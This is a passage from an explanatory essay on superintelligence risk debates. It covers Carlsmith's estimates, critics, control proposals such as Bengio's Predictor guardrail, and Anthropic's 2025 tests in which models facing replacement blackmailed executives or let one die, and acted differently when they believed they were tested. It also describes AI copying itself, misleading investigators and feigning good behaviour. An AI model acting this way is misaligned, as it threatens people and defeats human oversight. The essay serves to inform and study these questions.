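Thorstad adds that nearly every system will have slightly wrong goals and that most such errors are harmless. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would not kill anyone to make that happen. Thorstad also put Russell's cancer scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which refused to give people tumours and explained why it would be wrong. Modern models understand instructions much better than the simple agents in the boat-racing and key experiments did, and Thorstad finds no example of a wrongly learned goal close to the scale a catastrophe would require.

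This is strong evidence that a superintelligence would know what people meant, but weaker evidence about what it would do. A model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish, as some have done in tests. A system that had learned a dangerous goal would also have a reason to give Thorstad's preferred answer. The lack of a catastrophic example is reassuring about the systems people have built so far, but those systems may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe.

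### Why a mistake might be permanent

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is more like a space probe than a bridge. When a bridge collapses, investigators find out why, and engineers usually build the next one better. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they may be unable to repair it after launch. Similarly, success with an AI system that people can still switch off does not guarantee success with one that they can't.

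Carlsmith compares AI with a nuclear accident. Radioactive material is hard to clean up, but it does not try to stop the cleanup. A capable AI system seeking power might copy itself to other computers, mislead the people investigating it or behave well until it was strong enough to resist them. In the last case, good behaviour would be very weak evidence that people could trust it.

However, Carlsmith does not think people would necessarily lose. He expects weaker systems to fail first, perhaps by stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and people to respond with recalls, laws and treaties. People have held back from other technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and most countries have rejected human cloning. These responses could be enough if AI improves gradually and developers fix the underlying problem rather than its symptoms.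 They might come too late if AI is designing its own successors, or if careful companies lose customers to careless ones.

### Whether a more intelligent system would gain power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that great intelligence would bring control of the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (how much it can change its surroundings). People today have much the same brains as they did 30,000 years ago but are far more powerful because of their knowledge, tools and institutions. They can use AI as another tool.

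On this view, keeping control means limiting AI's power. A company can give an agent only the access it needs, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when something looks wrong. The company can also require good results on unimportant work before trusting the agent with anything that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), deny that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary, and expect controlling AI to make up a growing part of people's jobs.

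It is useful to distinguish intelligence from power, because a brilliant system with no network connection and nobody to talk to can do very little. But intelligence helps explain how people got their tools, and a chimpanzee given a factory could not run it. An intelligent system could also gain power by being useful, because companies give more access to agents that do more work. Limits on access therefore depend on people continuing to enforce them when doing so is expensive.

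In a note on Anthropic's measurements of AI progress, Narayanan argues that even if AI completely automated well-defined tasks, people would still have the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He calls this human bottleneck "essential for remaining in control". He thinks the balance "can break" under full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, and he would rather regulate that than superintelligence itself. He does not think Anthropic's results show that it is close, but he and the people he disagrees with are worried about much the same process.

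Others doubt that any one system would get far enough ahead to take over. LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no one would keep a decisive lead, and that defences improve along with attacks. He expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

That would help against a single rogue system if the other systems were trustworthy. But if competing companies use similar training methods, their systems may share the same flaws, and the assistants may fail in the same way as the attackers. Carlsmith's argument also applies without a single winner, because many systems could seek power separately until people had none left. A short lead could also become more important if AI sped up research. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years at the old pace.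 Naam doubts that self-improvement would cause such an acceleration, as the title of *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) suggests.

An economist's objection is that a superintelligence might not destroy people after a takeover, even if it is misaligned, wants resources and is much stronger than they are (Thompson, 2026, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*). If people can move to territory that a rival system controls, each system has to limit what it takes or lose its workers. If one system rules everywhere, it has an interest in keeping people productive. Even if it has no long-term stake in humanity, people can refuse to produce more than they need to live, so it may have to pay them in advance. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the system and it does not care about the future.

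Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year and would keep working if a superintelligence took 30 of that each year. Seizing everything would bring it 100 once, but taking 30 a year would bring it 120 by the fourth year, so a patient ruler would prefer to tax people. But if it could use the same land and energy to produce 200 a year without them, it would do better to get rid of them. Thompson's argument therefore depends on people making something the superintelligence could not get with fewer resources on its own, and even then they would live under a ruler they could not remove.

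### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and assigned each a probability. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. An *existential catastrophe* destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise were certain |
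|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best people at work that brings power | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
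| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% would alone bring the total to 10.3%. If the world would probably react in time, and premise 5 is therefore reduced from 40% to 10%, the total falls to 1.3%.

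The first two premises look much more likely now than they did in 2021. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the result would be 9.9%. Someone who also gave each of the last four premises a 95% probability would get 81%. So someone can accept the argument's structure and end up either fairly calm or terrified, depending mainly on how hard they think it is to train AI safely and to recover from failure.

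Predicted timelines have changed as well. In November 2026, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Carlsmith warns readers not to take his figures too seriously. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Geoffrey Hinton's figures vary too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes him calling 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and also quotes him saying in April 2024 that he actually put the existential threat above 50%.

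Some critics distrust any argument with so many steps. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman found with forecasters, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps helps correct for this. But multiplying can also make the total too low. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, and ten premises at 90% each give only 35%. When estimating a later premise, people may also forget to assume that the earlier ones are true. For example, if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably failed to control it several times, so another failure is more likely.

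Carlsmith checked this estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that the check is weak because he already had the first answer in mind. He also thinks predictions this specific are usually wrong, and that his friends and colleagues are unusually worried about AI, which may have influenced him. On the other hand, his estimate leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways.

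Optimists need long arguments too. In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The length of their arguments is therefore little reason to distrust pessimists more than optimists.

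### Which steps divide people

In the same study, Koçak and colleagues looked for the points on which the podcast's guests disagreed. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and sort these into facts about the present, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find *root disagreements*, meaning those that would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

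Beliefs about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements about existential risk, forecasts 26%, facts 19%, and values only 11%. Facts made up nearly 39% of the premises, so guests argued about them much less than they mentioned them.

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he expects other AI systems to help contain failures. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep modifying itself and believes that people would get no second chance. Neither thinks that superintelligence would automatically be good, so they agree about orthogonality in the sense that matters most, but they disagree about whether people could correct a superintelligence in time.

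People also disagree about what goals a superintelligence would have. The most common pessimistic explanation, which appeared in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and six optimistic arguments relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it.

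The guests on one podcast do not represent everyone, and the models inferred unstated premises in about three quarters of the arguments. Values would probably matter more in a debate with Sutton, who does not think human DNA is sacred. Still, the finding is encouraging for most people who want humanity to survive, because evidence can help settle disagreements about causes and forecasts. But the most decisive evidence about a superintelligence might arrive only after someone has built one.

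### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large risks from technology, published a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

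The signatories came from groups that rarely agree. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists AI researchers including Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Others include the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

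The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes further than the poll results, because people who didn't support unregulated development could be undecided, or want some regulation, without opposing the race.

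Signatories describe the demand differently. Russell said it only required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that many researchers had requested in 2023. The wording supports both readings, because the prohibition would last until people met its conditions, which may be impossible.

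A serious objection to the statement's conditions is that they may never be met. The statement does not define "broad" or "strong", or name anyone to judge whether scientists and the public have agreed. Researchers disagree about how AI would behave and whether people could correct it, and the first condition requires consensus on both. If Yampolskiy is right that permanent control is impossible, the required consensus could never honestly form. Developers might also need to experiment with very advanced systems to show that superintelligence is safe, and a strict prohibition could forbid those experiments.

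Supporters can reply that people already treat other dangerous products this way. A drug company may not sell a medicine without proving it safe, even if the proof is difficult. If nobody can ever show that superintelligence is controllable, that is a good reason not to build it. The comparison is imperfect because a company can test a drug on a few volunteers, while superintelligence allows no such small, safe trial, but that is hardly a reason to demand less evidence.

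The stronger objection is that a permanent prohibition could deprive people of enormous benefits, if Bostrom's assumptions are right. Several signatories deny that people would have to give up so much. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and argued that controllable tools built to help people now could provide AI's benefits much more safely.

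## The view that AI research should aim at something else

If Harari is right that controllable tools could provide AI's benefits, superintelligence would be a poor goal even if it were harmless. Several critics reject the goal of surpassing people for similar reasons, which don't depend on AI causing extinction. Some of them have designed alternatives, including Anthony Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio. Both fear extinction, but someone who doesn't could still prefer their proposals.

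### A target without a definition

At a leading machine-learning conference, sixteen researchers argued against making AGI a goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six traps that keep a field from choosing good goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
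| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree | The term "AGI" itself |
| Supercharging bad science | Researchers make claims too vague to test | Calling it "imagination" when a model links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice of values as a technical matter | Defining intelligence without asking which abilities are worth having |
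| Goal lottery | Luck or money decides which goals a field adopts | Chasing top benchmark scores that predict little about real use |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for | Advertising a system for "any environment", which nobody can test |
| Normalized exclusion | Few people get to set the goals | Universities that cannot afford enough computing power |

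OpenAI illustrates the first trap. Its charter defines AGI by what a system can do, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports of an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI reaches AGI when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A hugely popular entertainment product could make that much without meeting the charter's definition, while a system that outperformed people at most work could meet the charter's definition but make less because competition kept its price low.

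They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more disciplines and communities help choose them. A hospital, for example, might ask for software that finds a certain cancer a year earlier. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they propose "the support and benefit of human beings".

They also consider the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better. They answer that people value AGI largely for uniting the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term is now too hyped for a careful definition to help.

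The overarching goal of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is hardly clearer, and OpenAI already says that its AGI will benefit all of humanity. The researchers can point to established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. These methods work well for the cancer software but less well for a system that helps customers and puts other people out of work, because someone has to decide whose benefit counts for more.

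A vague goal can also produce good engineering. Companies that set out to build AGI have since built models that prove major theorems, so the charge of hype is weaker than it was in 2025. This doesn't show that those theorems were the right thing to aim at, and 25 Fields Medal winners complained in September 2026 that companies were using famous problems as benchmarks.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

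Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking Bengio at a conference how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* calls an AI superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks".

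Naavi's *The AI Technology Page* reproduces Vallor's reply to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Colossus, a British computer of the Second World War, broke codes faster than people could, but nobody thinks it was more than human. Outperforming people at more tasks would make a machine more than human only if a human being is "nothing more than a particularly versatile task-completion machine", a belief Vallor thinks the definition encourages. Researchers once hoped to build a mind equal to a person's, but OpenAI's charter counts only work that somebody will pay for.

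In a hospice, for example, a machine might outperform a nurse at measuring doses, keeping records and noticing changes in a patient's breathing. But the patient may still want company from someone who will also die one day. Managers who think of nursing as a list of tasks may replace the nurse and believe that the patient has lost nothing.

This is a good reason to choose goals more carefully, but it doesn't address Bengio's warning. He uses "superhuman" for systems that people might be unable to control, and a system can be hard to control without having empathy. Vallor is also very sure that AI tools are "dark inside", though nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Her point about the nurse would still hold if she were wrong, because a conscious machine would still not share the patient's situation.

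Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He rejected the picture of machines overtaking people from outside and asked listeners to think of superintelligence as a collective system that regulates itself. A city fits this description because it feeds millions of people, though no one in it knows how to do all the work involved. But the people in a city have influence partly because it depends on their work, and if machines did every job better, the city could keep running without its people.

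### The Turing Trap

In 1950, Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that imitating people has been the field's goal ever since, and that if it succeeds, the economy could stop needing most people, leaving them poor and unable to do anything about it.

He distinguishes automation, where a machine does what a worker already does, from augmentation, where a machine lets the worker do something new. Suppose a company makes goods worth 100 with a worker's help and 20 without it. The worker's cooperation is worth 80, and if the two sides split that evenly, the worker gets 40. A machine that imitates the worker might let the company make 90 alone. The worker's cooperation is then worth 10, and the worker gets 5. If a different machine doubles what they make together to 200 but is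 useless without the worker, cooperation is worth 180 and the worker gets 90.

A government could tax the owners of machines that imitate people and pay everyone an income. Brynjolfsson worries that people who contribute nothing the economy needs would have little power to stop a later government from cancelling the payments. Much useful knowledge has always been in workers' heads, where no employer can own it, but a company can own that knowledge once it has it in software.

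Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is unambitious. He imagines Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, automating every job in ancient Greece. Nobody would have had to herd sheep or make clay pots, but the Greeks would still have lacked antibiotics and aeroplanes. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods, and about 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but airlines hired more pilots because cheaper flights attracted so many more travellers.

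Brynjolfsson accepts machines that outperform people. A machine that sees X-rays, for example, does something no eye can and makes doctors more useful. He objects to the goal of copying human abilities. He thinks companies pursue it too often because wages are usually their largest cost, and because replacing a worker with a machine in an existing task is easier than redesigning the business.

The distinction between automation and augmentation is not always clear. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap* summarizes an objection by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who wrote that "one person's substitute is another's complement". Software that reads scans competes with radiologists, but it could let a nurse in a village clinic make diagnoses that used to require a specialist. Augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If a tool makes each translator twice as productive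 and demand grows by only half, a quarter of the translators are no longer needed.

Some of Brynjolfsson's evidence is also dated. His finding that machine learning could not do all the tasks of any of 950 occupations predates agents that finish day-long software projects. A worker whose job still includes a few tasks that AI can't do may also have much less bargaining power than one whose job consists mostly of such tasks. Augmentation works only while people have something to add, which they would not if AI outperformed them at everything. Brynjolfsson's argument therefore counts against aiming for such AI, even if it is perfectly safe.

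### Whom the talk of superintelligence serves

In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology make themselves seem indispensable, and that their warnings attract money and draw attention away from harms that AI already does.

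O'Sullivan gives many examples of those harms. Software sets the pace for warehouse workers and can dismiss those who fall behind. People in poor countries look at images of abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter them. Police forces use facial recognition to identify protesters. None of this requires superintelligence, and governments could regulate it now.

O'Sullivan also argues that companies make AGI more likely by calling it inevitable. Investors fund work on AGI because they think it is coming, researchers go where the money is, and other kinds of AI get less funding and fewer researchers. This is a useful corrective to Sutton, who treats succession as certain, because people can decide not to fund a future that would take hundreds of billions of dollars to bring about.

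However, a warning can be both profitable and true. A company that sells flood defences gains from predictions of floods, but residents still need to know how high the river is. O'Sullivan notes that forecasts of human-level AI have slipped for decades. That was a fair reason for doubt, but the gains of 2026 have made it much weaker. The theory also does not fit well with Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down, unless rules would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals.

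People also do not have to choose between addressing present and future harms. O'Sullivan's main American example of misplaced attention is a 2023 executive order that the government had already rescinded when the essay appeared. The repeal removed provisions on civil rights and labour as well as those on powerful future models. In his FAQ, Bengio rejects the supposed choice and calls for regulation of all AI harms, with human rights at its core.

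O'Sullivan recommends replacing the race with AI that is accountable to the people it affects. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada treats data as something a community owns and must agree to share. Unions have negotiated contract clauses on the software that manages their members and pushed for the right to audit it. Cities could let citizens' assemblies decide whether the police may use facial recognition. These measures would give people more say over AI but would not by themselves stop a company elsewhere from building superintelligence.

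### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, offers a plan aimed at such companies. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He would allow systems that have any two. For example, a self-driving car lacks generality, a modest personal assistant lacks high intelligence, and an "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action lacks autonomy.

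He expects people to lose control of a system with all three even if it tries to obey. He asks readers to imagine being the chief executive of a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. The staff may be loyal, but the chief executive could not follow what they were doing and would end up approving decisions they had already made.

His plan begins with limits on computing power, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. No model could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total or run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By his rough conversion, the speed limit equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Few companies can make such chips, so governments could require them to build in controls. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. The time it takes to answer a coded message could also show roughly where it is. Because signals cannot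 travel faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

Aguirre admits that the limits would weaken over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve after five years what would have taken almost a hundred times as much computation at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or instead regulate what systems can do.

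Liability would discourage companies from combining the three properties in systems below the limit. Developers who combined them would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, while those who left out one property or proved their system safe would face milder rules. Financial liability alone would not deter every company. Suppose a system would earn a company $10 billion a year but had a 1% yearly chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year, so the system isn't worth building. But a company with assets of $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 billion a year, and it would still expect to profit. Aguirre therefore wants executives to be personally liable, courts to have the power to halt dangerous work, and regulators to license the most capable systems before anyone develops them.

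Keeping the properties apart is harder. Aguirre concedes that improving one tends to improve the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. A programmer could write a short loop that asks an oracle what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. Aguirre's rules would therefore have to cover what customers do with a system as well as how its developer built it.

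### A predictor without aims

Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes training AI to have no goals. The "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) would explain the world and estimate probabilities. The paper proposes using it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and research how to build superintelligence more safely. So Bengio objects to building superintelligent agents now, rather than to superintelligence as such.

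*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Scientist AI would work. Current models learn to continue human writing and may pick up human drives in the process. Developers then reward answers that please people, which may teach a model to influence them. The Scientist AI would learn from data that separates facts from claims. If a character in a novel says "I will not let them switch me off", the data would record that the character said this in that novel. The system would try to explain the sentence, as a biologist explains a bird's alarm call without making one.

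The system, called the Predictor, then learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given the evidence. Training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. A forecast can still change events. For example, voters may stay home because they have read that one candidate will win by a landslide. The 2025 paper therefore suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

The Predictor can also serve as a guardrail for other systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance of harm with and without the patch, and the guardrail compares the two on a logarithmic scale. If the patch raises the chance of a serious failure from 0.01% to 0.1%, the odds rise about tenfold, a difference of 2.3 on that scale. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the installation.

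Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because a disaster would require it to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a harmful plan had to pass 20 checks, and the Predictor had an independent 10% chance of getting each one wrong. The plan would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of passing them all, but a 1 in 10 chance if a single flaw caused all 20 errors. The risk therefore depends largely on whether training could favour a shared flaw. Bengio and colleagues argue that it does not directly do so, because it never rewards the Predictor for outcomes.

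The proof does not cover deliberate misuse by people or errors caused by too little data. It also assumes there is a reliable way to separate facts from claims, but Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for one, not a finished method. They acknowledge that someone could use the Predictor as part of an agent.

No working version is on the market. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 with $40 million, plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. False alarms could be a practical difficulty. If agents took a million actions a day and 100 were harmful, a guardrail that wrongly blocked 1% of safe actions would stop about 10,000 safe actions and at most 100 harmful ones. Customers would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking an action.

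### Humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, wants to keep the word "superintelligence" but narrow its meaning. In Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), he describes systems that excel in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and stay "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". He rejects building "an unbounded entity with total autonomy".

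In the same article, Suleyman defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance at all tasks, which a medical system would not do. He seems to want what Bostrom calls "domain-specific" superintelligence. Erler and Müller (2025) explain in *AI as IA* that Bostrom applies the term to systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, because it vastly outperforms people in one field and is useless elsewhere. But Suleyman also promises companions that ease daily life, raise productivity and tailor education to each student. Those would need to be fairly general, and his article gives no rule for when a companion has become too general.

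Microsoft has since been more specific about control. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the company's draft code, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get around a rule. For example, an agent without permission to repair a database would have to report this instead of using an employee's password.

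This ranking is a real choice because it sometimes makes the product less useful. But it does not limit how capable or general a model may become, and how well a written rule works depends on the training that instils it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it before starting to apply it in 2027.

### Whether narrower AI can deliver the benefits

Aguirre, Bengio and Suleyman all assume that people can have most of AI's benefits without superhuman agents that can do everything. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre promises "(almost) everything humanity wants" from tools.

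AlphaFold is the best evidence for this view. By 2022 DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predictions of the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories had worked out in decades of experiments. AlphaFold outperforms people at this important task, but it cannot do anything else and makes no plans. Biologists decide which proteins to study and what to do with the results.

Specialized AI is also being used to develop treatments. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the protein targeted by rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 patients. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) announced the start of a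 larger Phase 3 trial in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Much of that time is spent treating patients and tracking their progress, which a more general AI would not obviously shorten.

Two recent results in mathematics are evidence for the opposite view. In November 2026, Claude, a general model that also writes software and answers everyday questions, produced the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with it, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that in the same month a research system running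 another Anthropic model proved a major conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that only specialized systems can do superhuman work, which Goldfeder and colleagues come close to suggesting. They are weaker evidence against Aguirre's view, because he would accept a general, brilliant system if it stayed passive. Still, a system that works for three days is hardly passive. In both cases a simple program could check the proof line by line, so nobody had to trust the model that wrote it, but biology has no such checker. A specialized system might have found the proofs with the same money and effort, but nobody has shown that.

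Another problem for the alternatives is that people like systems that act for them. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half. OpenAI's competing agents can send email and make purchases. Neither company's product is superhuman at everything, but companies that earn money from autonomy have a reason to add it to their most capable general models. A developer that offers only a tool will probably lose customers unless the law restrains its competitors too.

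Aguirre acknowledges that tools would bring cures more slowly and calls this "a real cost". He argues that humanity can build AGI later, once it is safe, and that almost everyone will still benefit. The exceptions would be people who died in the meantime of something AGI could have cured, who could number up to 600 million in ten years.

Narrow AI would still pose some dangers. Aguirre expects tools to displace many workers and make scams and manipulation easier, and he is unsure whether people could manage such tools. Erler and Müller also think that superhuman systems confined to single fields could threaten many occupations. The trap Brynjolfsson describes could therefore arise without AGI.

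Specialized tools can already predict protein shapes and help design drugs. It is unclear whether they could also make the discoveries that Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on, such as noticing that a bacterial immune system could edit genes. An oracle might be able to make them if they take broad knowledge, but not if they take long independent work. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can propose hypotheses and design experiments without having goals, but nobody can compare a Scientist AI's discoveries with an agent's until someone builds a capable one. A cure for ageing is even less certain, since no kind of AI has come close to one.

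Some benefits depend on autonomy. A tool can help a parent fill in a tax return, but only an agent can do it while the parent sleeps. Many such errands don't require superhuman ability, and Aguirre's rules would allow an agent with modest abilities to do them. But an economy in which nobody had to work would need agents that could do nearly everything people do, and Aguirre's limits are meant to prevent such agents.

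## Whether AI misbehaviour confirms the fear or repeats the stories

AI agents that fall far short of superintelligence have already blackmailed people in simulations, cheated on tasks and broken into real companies' computers. People who think that surpassing humans is dangerous see this behaviour as an early form of what they predicted. Two less alarming explanations are that the tests may push a system into behaviour it would never show in normal use, or that the system may be imitating the rebellious machines in the fiction its developers trained it on.

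These explanations lead to different predictions. If a bad test causes the misbehaviour, the misbehaviour should stop when the test is fair. If the system is copying fiction, it should misbehave mostly in situations that resemble a plot, and less often if developers change the text the system is trained on. But if training has given the system goals that conflict with what people want, it should also misbehave in ordinary situations, whenever that helps it achieve those goals.

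### The blackmail tests of 2025

Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for harmful actions that a model chooses by itself in pursuit of a goal. In 2025 it tested 16 models, its own and other companies', by giving them work in simulated firms. In one simulation, the model handled a company's email and had instructions to pursue a particular goal. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

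*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's summary of the tests, in which Anthropic attributes the harmful actions to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. In a more extreme simulation, the executive was trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Fortune (2025) reported that most models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived".

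The blackmail scenario was also contrived. The emails told the model about a threat, a deadline and a secret affair, and left it few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail. The testers included the affair to see whether the model would use it. The rates therefore show that testers can push models into blackmail, but they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail its employer.

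Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's runs in a blackmail test by whether the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real or that it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as playing along with the testers, which should have been more common when the model wrote that it was in a test. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, but the gap suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are.

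Later models resorted to blackmail much less often in testing. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes Anthropic's claim that its models have never done so since Claude Haiku 4.5. Silicon Canals points out that Anthropic qualifies this in a footnote, acknowledging that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still resorted to blackmail in fewer than 1% of runs and that later models may have read about the test during training.

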